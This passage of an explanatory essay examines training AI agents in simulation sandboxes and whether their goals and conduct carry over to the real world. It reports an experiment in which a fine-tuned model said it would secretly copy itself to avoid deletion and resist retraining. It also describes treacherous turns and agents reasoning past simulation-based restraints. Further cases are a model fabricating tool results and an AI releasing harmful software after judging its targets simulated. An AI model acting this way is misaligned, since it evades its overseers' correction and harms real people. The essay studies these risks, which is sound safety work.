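The researchers deliberately put these characters into the model, and they don't expect natural failures to look much like this. Their result shows that a model can perform well in training and refuse everywhere else, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce such a model.

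### What more varied training can fix

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much better at going for it in new places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) concentrates training on situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. This approach is promising but does not yet prevent goal misgeneralization in all cases.

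The designers of the kingdom could likewise have some villagers ask for help without ringing a bell. They can do this for each ambiguity they think of, but they cannot vary the fact that everyone the agent meets is simulated. The counterpart of the 2% of levels would be some training with real people, but a simbox is meant to keep an untested agent away from real people.

Perhaps the agent could sort out its goals after it arrives. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that continued to learn in the new levels, without any information about rewards, generalised to the correct goal. The kingdom agent would similarly learn in the real world that bells and people in need are different things. It would then know that its possible goals differ, but it would need some further reason to prefer the one its makers intended.

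Developers of language models have had mixed results in getting good conduct to carry over to situations unlike those in training. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas that resembled one of its tests. The model then did better on that test but not in separate audits. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, improved conduct more broadly, even though this material looked nothing like the test. A simbox that trains an AI on situations resembling its final test could therefore raise the AI's score without improving its conduct elsewhere.

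### When the goal refers to things that do not exist

The agent that dislikes bells can still find bells in our world, but other goals lose their meaning outside the simulation. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep the villagers' souls safe from demons, and it then learns that there are no demons and that a soul was a line in a database. Its new beliefs are accurate, but they don't determine which of its options would serve that goal.

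de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what exists, and the crisis comes when the agent replaces a model in whose terms somebody had defined its goal. For example, programmers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms for the goal to refer to.

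The proposed solution is to translate each state in the new model into states of the old one, and then use the old values. In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers the corridor has five cells.

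A program searched for the best translation between the models of the two corridors. A good translation lets either model be used in place of the other. For example, the program could convert a position in the new corridor to one in the old corridor, predict the result of a step to the left there, convert that result back, and get nearly the same answer as a direct prediction. The translated positions also had to match in what the agent would see. The program measured the mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and looked for the translation with the smallest total.

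The value of a new cell is then the average value of its old counterparts, weighted by their probabilities. For comparison, the last column of the table adds a different goal, where the agent wanted to stand in the third of the four cells.

| New cell | Counterpart in the old corridor | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
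| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Cell 2 or cell 3, about half each | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end stays the same, because both corridors have a right end and the agent can see it. The goal of standing in the third cell becomes a strong preference for the fourth cell and a weaker one for the third. The programmers might have wanted the agent two steps from the left end or one step from the right end, but they never had to decide which, because in the old corridor both were the third cell.

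De Blanc makes clear that this method is a first attempt for very small models. It would take far too much computation for large ones, and it doesn't cover an agent that gets new sensors, such as the kingdom agent when its makers connect it to cameras.

A good structural match can also be the wrong one. Suppose the kingdom agent wants to protect villagers. It now knows that they were programs and has to decide what in our world corresponds to them. Human beings look and talk like villagers, but the programs stored on the rack are the same kind of thing as villagers. If the agent chose the programs, it might defend the rack against the engineers without holding a false belief about either.

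Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because an agent has inputs whatever it believes about the world. AIXI's goal is defined this way. But the designers care about the world outside the agent, and the signal is only a proxy for that. After the transition, an agent that wants reward would still want it, and would now know that the reward comes from a machine within its reach.

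Cannell's design handles this better because the agent's goal is to serve the other agents around it, and Cannell argues that the concept of an intelligent agent doesn't depend on any particular physics. Someone who wants things is recognisable both in a kingdom with magic and in a city without it. If the agent's goal really is to help whoever is around it, it will still have someone to help after the transition, although it must decide whether the programs on the rack count among those it should help.

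The agent also has to acquire that goal correctly. Cannell expects designers to attach altruism to the right part of the agent's mind at a particular stage of its development, much as a young animal learns whom to follow. He notes that this process fails in animals raised in surroundings too unlike those of their ancestors. An agent that grows up among simulated villagers could become attached to something that only villagers have.

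People have mostly kept their goals through milder crises of this kind. For example, they still wanted warm houses after physicists gave up the idea that heat is a fluid. That is some reason for optimism about ordinary goals, but those people had felt warm and cold all along, and they stayed in the same world, unlike an AI that moves out of a simulation.

### Good behaviour that depended on a mistake

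An agent's goals can also stay the same after the transition while its reasons for behaving well disappear. An agent that is kind only because it expects judgement after death invalidates Cannell's test, and it becomes dangerous to others if it leaves the simulation and stops expecting that judgement.

Suppose theft is worth 10 to the agent, and it believes there is a 5% chance that a god will punish theft with a loss of 1,000. The expected value of stealing is 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40, so the agent does not steal. After the transition, it learns how its world worked and lowers its estimate of the chance of punishment to 0.1%. The expected value of stealing is now 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 9, so the agent steals, even though its values have not changed and its beliefs are more accurate. It would steal at any estimate below 1%.

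The religious agent was partly right, because somebody outside its world was watching and scoring its behaviour. Cannell remarks that religions of judgement come closer to the truth for simulated beings. Not every religion would cause the problem. Cannell notes that the Aztecs reserved a special paradise for people who died by lightning, drowning or certain diseases, and an agent that believed this would have no selfish reason to be kind.

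The same problem can arise without any gods. An agent might be honest because the kingdom's guards caught every thief, or gentle because it believed the villagers were its relatives. The designers could check whether good conduct depends on beliefs like these by running copies of the agent with different beliefs removed, but they would need to know which beliefs to remove.

Learning the truth could also give the agent a new motive to do harm. According to another forum proposal for simulated training, an agent released into the real world will discover that its makers lied to it about the nature of reality and shut down many earlier agents, some of which may have suffered. The agent might then want revenge.

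The author suggests rehearsing this. Humans would play characters who lie to, insult and destroy AIs, and the designers would check whether other agents stay well behaved even after becoming more powerful than those characters. The agents would be expected to act like a police officer who obeys the law after someone has killed a colleague. But the author admits that the rehearsal might be cruel, and that the officer, unlike the AI, can hope for justice in court. The rehearsal also leaves out the hardest part, because an agent that watches a character lie to somebody else has not yet discovered that its own whole life was a deception.

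A critic of the proposal replies that relations with a humanlike mind should be more cooperative than adversarial, and that an AI must understand our real world to be aligned with it. The author hopes this is wrong, because if an AI must know the truth about its world to be aligned, people could not safely practise alignment in a simulation first. Cannell's plan has the same difficulty, at least for any agent that leaves the simbox with its memories.

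### One new fact and what it changed

Nobody has yet told an agent from a simbox the truth, but in August 2026 a forum writer described a small experiment on how one new fact changes a language model's behaviour. The invented fact was that, in 2027, a consortium of universities assesses 14 leading AI systems that can work independently for long periods and concludes that 11 of them are moral persons with genuine claims on the people who use them.

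The experimenter used Slocum and colleagues' method to teach this to Qwen3-32B, training it on 6,903 artificial documents. The model readily adopted the belief. The experimenter then asked it 50 questions about an AI that had stolen from its user's bitcoin wallet because it did degrading work without pay. The untrained model almost never sided with the AI, while the trained model did so in 38% of its answers. An untrained model that had only read a summary of the report sided with the AI considerably more often than the trained model.

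Another AI model then held longer conversations with the trained model in seven scenarios, usually five times each. The largest change came in an interview about AI welfare. In one conversation, the trained model called itself a moral person, although the report did not cover it. It said it would secretly copy itself to another server to avoid deletion and would resist training meant to remove this tendency. It still regarded disabling its own shutdown as illegitimate.

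In five of the other six scenarios, which included shutdowns and disputes over resources at work, the model behaved much as it had before. In the sixth, it often made up tool results, so we can learn little about its new belief from those scores. The belief seemed to affect its behaviour mainly when something, such as a mention of the year 2027, reminded it of the report.

The experimenter asks whether the model's values changed at all. It may have always valued moral persons and only come to count AIs among them. If so, one factual belief was enough to make a model with acceptable values say it was willing to deceive its operators. The study covers one model and one fact, and what the model said in an interview is weak evidence of what it would do. But an agent that leaves a simbox would learn thousands of facts about AIs and their makers, and would be reminded of them constantly.

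### Keeping the agent in doubt

If an agent might behave worse once it knows it is in the real world, its makers could try to keep it uncertain about that. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses *anthropic capture*, in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and therefore tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward.

The idea works even on an AI with bad goals. Suppose that good behaviour brings a reward *R* if the AI is in a simulation and nothing otherwise, while seizing power brings a gain *G* if the world is real and nothing otherwise. The AI should behave well when

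odds that it is in a simulation > *G* / *R*

If the reward is a hundred times the gain, about a 1% chance of being in a simulation is enough, but if the gain is a hundred times the reward, the AI has to be more than 99% sure that it is in one.

The protection can wear off. In the earlier example of the two Earths, an agent starts with odds of nine to one that it is in a simulation, which would show a flaw on 10% of days. If *R* and *G* are equal and the agent sees no flaw, it behaves well for about three weeks and then tries to seize power. The AI must also guess correctly what its simulators want. If it thinks they are studying wars, it may start a war.

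A forum participant proposed a stronger version called "Paranoid AI", which always believes that it is in a simulation and still in training. It would therefore never make a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed. The same participant considered the idea fatally flawed because the safety of a possibly superintelligent system should not depend on its never proving a true statement such as "I'm not in a simulation". The participant made the same objection to keeping an AI from knowing that it *is* in a simulation.

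The objection is stronger in the case of ignorance, because a single flaw can reveal a simulation but no observation can rule one out. Paranoid AI could therefore reason perfectly and never be certain that it is in the real world. It could still become dangerous, because for some stakes a modest shift in the odds is enough to change how it acts.

Another participant suggests making the AI care only about what happens one level up, in the world of its simulators. The AI would have nothing to gain in this world, so it would act as if it were in a simulation as long as it gave this a probability above zero. This removes the need for a false belief, but the makers would have to give the AI a very strange goal and be confident that it had generalised correctly. The AI would also be behaving well in an attempt to get out of the simulation it might be in.

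In a separate discussion, someone proposes giving an AI axioms that lead it to conclude there is an endless chain of simulators. Even after escaping one simulation, the AI would expect to be at the mercy of the next simulator, whereas an AI that believed in only one level would have nothing to fear once it escaped. A critic answers that the AI could misbehave once and see what happened. If nobody shut it down, it would know that either there were no simulators or they didn't mind.

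An AI with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior would never disobey its given policy, because it would be nearly certain that disobedience leads to hell. But its makers would still have to specify a good policy, and the AI would follow that policy even where it was plainly doing harm.

Doubt about reality restrains a selfish AI, which fears that someone is watching, but it makes a kind AI careless. Suppose a kind AI thinks there is a 99% chance that the people in front of it aren't real. If it believes that simulated people don't matter, it will give a harm to them one hundredth of its proper weight. When Mythos 5 published harmful software on the real internet, it had dismissed its targets as part of a simulation. Developers who were sure which kind of AI they had would have little reason to keep it in doubt, since they would tell the kind one the truth and would not release the selfish one.

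### Beliefs and goals together

An agent's beliefs and goals can therefore each be right or wrong. The table gives an example of every combination after the transition.

| | Its goals are good in the real world | Its goals were good only in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Its beliefs update** | It sees that the people on its cameras are real and helps them as it helped the villagers. The remaining danger is ordinary error. | It learns how fire alarms work and disables them to stop the noise. The danger is skilled pursuit of the wrong goal, possibly in secret. |
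| **Its beliefs do not update** | It treats a sick child with a healing spell and sends the doctor away. The danger is well-meant harm. | It wants a throne and tries to win it with spells that fail. The danger is limited while its mistakes get in its way, but its other skills may still work. |

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal failures may be worse than capability failures, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* repeats a similar warning from Ngo and colleagues that making an AI's capabilities more robust without fixing its goals could worsen outcomes. Learning quickly about a new world is one of those capabilities, so by this reasoning an agent with bad goals is more dangerous once its beliefs update.

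However, the bottom row is more dangerous than the argument implies. The argument holds for an agent whose mistakes make it bad at everything, but an agent can be wrong about a single matter, such as whether its targets are real, and still be very good at breaking into computers. Such an agent could do as much harm by accident as another does deliberately.

The makers also can't count on an agent staying in its column as its beliefs improve. If it wanted to protect villagers and now has to choose between people and programs, its goal may become a bad one during the update. The agent that was honest because it feared the gods was in the right-hand column from the start, but nobody could have known this from its behaviour in the kingdom.

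## If only the agent's design leaves the simulation

The defender of simulation also replied to the sceptic that only the agent's design would leave the simbox. Engineers would then train a new agent of that design in the real world. Because the new agent would have no simulated past, it would never have to revise its beliefs on leaving a simulation.

### What could leave the simbox

An agent's memories record what has happened to it, its weights store its skills and general beliefs, and its design consists of its architecture and learning rules. What the agent has to revise depends on which of these the engineers carry over.

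| What leaves the simbox | What the agent has to revise in the real world |
|---|---|
| Weights and memories | Its beliefs about nature, its own mind, where it is and what its past life was |
| Weights without memories | Its beliefs about nature and its own mind, with no memory of the kingdom to explain them |
| Memories without weights, as a written record | Nothing, unless it takes the record for a true history of our world |
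| Architecture and learning rules | Nothing that it learned in the kingdom, because it was never there |

Erasing the agent's memories but keeping its weights could make it harder for the agent to update its beliefs. An agent that remembers casting spells can tell that something has changed when a spell fails. Without those memories, it would still expect spells to work, but it would have no past success to compare with the failure.

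A new agent avoids these problems. It learns in a world with computers, so it can easily represent the fact that it runs on one. It has no gods from a simulated kingdom to stop believing in, and it never discovers that its whole life was a deception. Like any AI that learns from the internet, it might still suspect that its surroundings are a test, especially once it has read about simboxes.

However, Cannell's designs would include trained circuits as well as code. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he suggests training some early agents in a simulated world, finding the circuits that represent what other agents want, and cutting away the rest of the network. Later agents would start with these circuits, which would help connect their own goals to the right part of their minds as they developed. But if the circuits learned in the simulation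 respond to something peculiar to simulated villagers, an agent raised in the real world will inherit that response.

### False assumptions in the design

A learned belief in dualism would stay behind with the old agent's weights, but an assumption built into the design would carry over. AIXI, for example, cannot represent damage to its own reasoning, no matter what it observes.

Cannell intends dualism to be true in a simbox, and for safety the simulated physics doesn't support computers. Nothing in the kingdom can damage an agent's reasoning, so a design with AIXI's flaw would make no mistakes about its own mind there, and the judges could not tell it apart from a sound design. The flaw would first matter when engineers trained a new agent in the real world, where damage to its processor can impair its reasoning.

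So the sceptic's worry about the "self-spot" still applies if only the design leaves the simulation. Simulated wine and head injuries could help here too, because a design that couldn't cope with disturbed thinking would do badly in the tests.

### A design that passes every test

The engineers must also assume that if a design produces altruistic agents in simulated worlds, it will do so in the real world. Like an agent that leaves a simulation, they are applying what they learned in one setting to another.

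Suppose a design gives its agents two built-in rules. They treat anything that answers them as a fellow agent, and they give equal weight to what each fellow agent wants. In the kingdom, only agents answer, and no two agents are alike. The agents share food and protect strangers, and in the final test the winner gives up its life for the others. The design passes in 300 simulated worlds.

The engineers then train a new agent of this design in a city of 100,000 people. It is so useful that they run 900,000 copies. Each copy counts both people and other copies as fellow agents, and it also gives some weight to the recorded voices that answer telephones. One summer there is too little electricity for both the data centre and the air conditioning in people's homes, and the agents have to choose which to power. About 90% of the fellow agents that each copy counts are other copies, so they choose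 the data centre and the homes lose power.

These agents know where they are and what they run on. They follow the rules that earned perfect scores in the simulated kingdom. That kingdom contained no humans, computers or copies, so the tests could not show what the rules would lead to in the real world.

An agent trained under Cannell's plan could easily never meet a copy of itself. He would rather spread copies of one mind across parallel worlds than put a hundred of them in the same world, because he thinks a world with that many copies would look less realistic and make a less useful test. In the real world, copying a trained agent is easy, and a successful one would probably meet copies of itself constantly.

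If the design failed in 1% of worlds like the simulated ones, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Since it passed all 300, its true failure rate in such worlds is probably below 1%. But our world is not a random draw from the worlds that the designers wrote. "This design is safe" and "this design is safe until somebody copies its agents" both predict a perfect record, so each success has a likelihood ratio of one between them, and the 300 tests leave the engineers' odds between the two hypotheses unchanged.

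Once someone thinks of copies, the designers can add them to the next simbox. They can do the same for most omissions they notice, but not for computers, because the agents are meant to stay ignorant of them.

### The argument about seed code

Forum users debated this problem in the comments on *the shard theory alignment scheme*, a post about a different plan for instilling values in language models. The user who advocates simboxes there is presumably Cannell, since the comments describe his proposal in detail, including the final choice between sacrifice and power, and mention a half-written longer post about it.

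The advocate uses "seed" for all the code that defines and trains an AI, without the trained weights, and considers finding the right seed the hard part. The advocate guesses that the seed would be about 100,000 lines of code, and that anyone with the seed of GPT-3, an early large language model, and a copy of the internet's text could train their own GPT-3 for a few million dollars. By comparison, the advocate puts DeepMind's research spending at about $500 million a year. If these proportions hold, throwing away the tested agents and training a new one adds little to the cost.

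A critic strongly supports sandbox testing before release but doesn't think it is enough. They fear that engineers will run the seed code in a sandbox and get a well-behaved AI, then run the same code with access to the real world and get a dangerous one.

Cannell, who advocates simboxes, agrees that they are not sufficient. He compares them to ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that researchers used to measure progress in image recognition. ImageNet alone did not produce a program that recognised objects as well as people do, because researchers still had to find a design that worked. Cannell calls simboxing "easy and necessary" in his essay, so he seems to regard the tests as necessary for progress but not sufficient for safety.

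The comparison shows why a good test doesn't guarantee a good design. The critic worries that a design will pass the test and then fail outside it. When an image classifier does that, its makers can usually correct it and try again, but the makers of a powerful AI might not get another chance.

The advocate also answers the critic's worry directly by proposing simulations varied enough to cover what might happen in the near future. The advocate thinks this is in some ways easier than simulating a nuclear weapon, where small errors in the physics can matter a great deal. In the advocate's view, intelligence and altruism work in much the same way in universes with very different physics.

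That is plausible for altruism in general. The fantasy kingdom can show whether an agent will share its food even if the kingdom's chemistry differs from ours. But the design with two rules failed because of who was in the world, not because of the physics.

The critic asks whether the simbox would contain real humans. Without them, the agents would first meet humans in the real world, but including them means somebody has to keep them safe. The advocate replies that humans might take part early on but aren't required, because the agents are meant to learn and serve the values of many different kinds of agent. An agent that can do this for any villager in the simbox should be able to do it for humans.

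The critic doubts that a simple, universal rule for recognising agents exists. A simple animatronic robot gives the critic a strong but false impression of agency, and an AI that tried to empower such robots would be making a mistake. The advocate accepts that people empathise with animals and even imaginary beings, and attributes this to an alignment mechanism that is "arguably overly general". But an AI that cares about too many things may give people too little weight, as the copies in the city did.

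*My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* describes how crude an innate detector can be. Some evidence suggests that the human brainstem has an inborn face detector that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. In mice, a detector for approaching birds responds to a dark blob that expands in the upper visual field. Such shortcuts work where they evolved but can fail in new environments. A design that engineers select in simulations could contain similar shortcuts, which might work on every simulated villager but fail on real people.

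Cannell and the critic in that discussion disagree about how much of this kind is built into people. Cannell thinks infants learn mainly from general drives to predict and control their surroundings, and that even the wish for social status develops this way. If he is right, an AI design could need fewer special detectors, so fewer could fail in the real world.

### Whether designs carry over

Cannell's position has better precedents than ImageNet. In the comments under *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?*, the defender of simulation compares an alignment design to the transformer, the network architecture behind most language models. Engineers who had seen transformers work on Wikipedia articles could reasonably expect them to work on news, and the architecture also proved useful for video, music and the game of Go.

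In those cases, the ability to learn carried over. A transformer learns to predict cruel text as readily as kind text, so its success doesn't show that a tendency to behave well will also carry over. Engineers also trained and tested transformers separately in each new field. For an altruistic design, the equivalent would be testing a powerful agent in the real world, and a simbox is meant to make that test safe.

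The defender's other precedent, the human genome, is evidence that a design for altruism can survive a change of world. The genome has changed little in 2,000 years, and people love and help one another about as well now as they did then, despite enormous changes in how they live. But people with nearly the same genome also become tyrants. Altruism varies between people, as Cannell assumes when he hopes to match the most altruistic humans, and some of that variation comes from upbringing.

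He argues that an agent's architecture doesn't strongly constrain what it becomes, and that most of developers' control over risk comes from choosing what the agent learns from. He says an architecture could be "completely unsafe" if scaled up and trained on the internet but "completely safe" in a simbox. His point is about containment, since an agent that knows nothing of our technology can't use it. But the more an agent's character depends on its upbringing, the less we can learn about an agent raised in our world by testing the same design in the kingdom.

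The new agent could also be dangerous early in its development. Cannell's agents begin by seeking power and knowledge for themselves, because he thinks they need this drive to learn, and altruism is supposed to replace it by the end of their development. A selfish young agent in a simbox can harm only other simulated agents, but the final training run takes place outside it. Even if tests show that agents in the kingdom become kind before they become powerful, the new agent might become powerful first because it can learn from our internet.

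### Realism against containment

Designers could make the tests more informative by making the simbox more like our world, but this would also give the agents more clues about what lies outside. A sympathetic reviewer of Cannell's essay *LOVE in a simbox* (2022) names this trade-off as their main concern. The reviewer is fairly confident that toy worlds can be rich enough to train an AI of human-level ability, and that researchers could keep it contained if they made that their top priority, but worries that they will trade containment off against other goals.

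The reviewer also doubts that a simbox would have enough computing power for a realistic society. A small village might reveal many kinds of psychopathic behaviour, but showing how an agent treats outsiders would take a larger population. Cannell replies that large populations need not use much more computing power, because many agents can share most of their weights. Minor characters need even less, and video games already generate vast worlds for them.

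The apparent size of the simulated world creates another problem. An agent in a world with few resources may be less ambitious than it would be in ours. If the world seems to have enough material for a planet-sized computer, the agent may try to build one, fail, and wonder why. The reviewer expects the simulation would probably shut down when an agent tried to use too many resources. That would keep the agent contained but end the test just as the agent became most ambitious.

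Mind uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer, shows the conflict most clearly. The reviewer considers it a key test of Cannell's method. A well-aligned AI would help people upload their minds if they wanted to, without pressing anyone who doubted the copy would be accurate. Cannell agrees that the test matters, and concedes that it may be harder to model in a world whose physics doesn't allow computers. A resurrection spell that always brings back the right person is a poor substitute, because the agent never has to judge whether a copy is good enough.

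The reviewer thinks there is a less than 1% chance that an AI would rapidly improve itself in the real world but be prevented from doing so in the simbox by something about the simbox. A simbox without computers could hardly test this intuition, because an agent that cannot access its own code there will not rewrite it, even if it would in the real world.

### What developers do now

AI developers today generally cannot give Cannell's reply, because they release the same trained networks that they tested in simulated tasks. For example, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared how the same trained model, GPT-5.4, behaved in tests and in real use.

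Developers also test unfinished versions, such as the early Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's hacking incidents, and may train them further before release. Further training changes the weights without resetting them, so habits from earlier training can remain. Mythos 5 may have kept such a habit when it acted on the real internet, if Anthropic is right that training so much in simulations makes models quick to assume they are in one.

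Unlike the agent in the kingdom, these models have read about computers, people and AI companies, so they don't need to discover that our world exists. They still need to recognise when they are acting in it.

A developer could try to follow Cannell's plan by discarding the tested network and training a new one of the same design. But the new network would have to learn to use software and carry out long tasks, and developers teach these skills largely in simulated environments. Unless the developer found another way to teach them, the new network would also have been trained partly in simulation.
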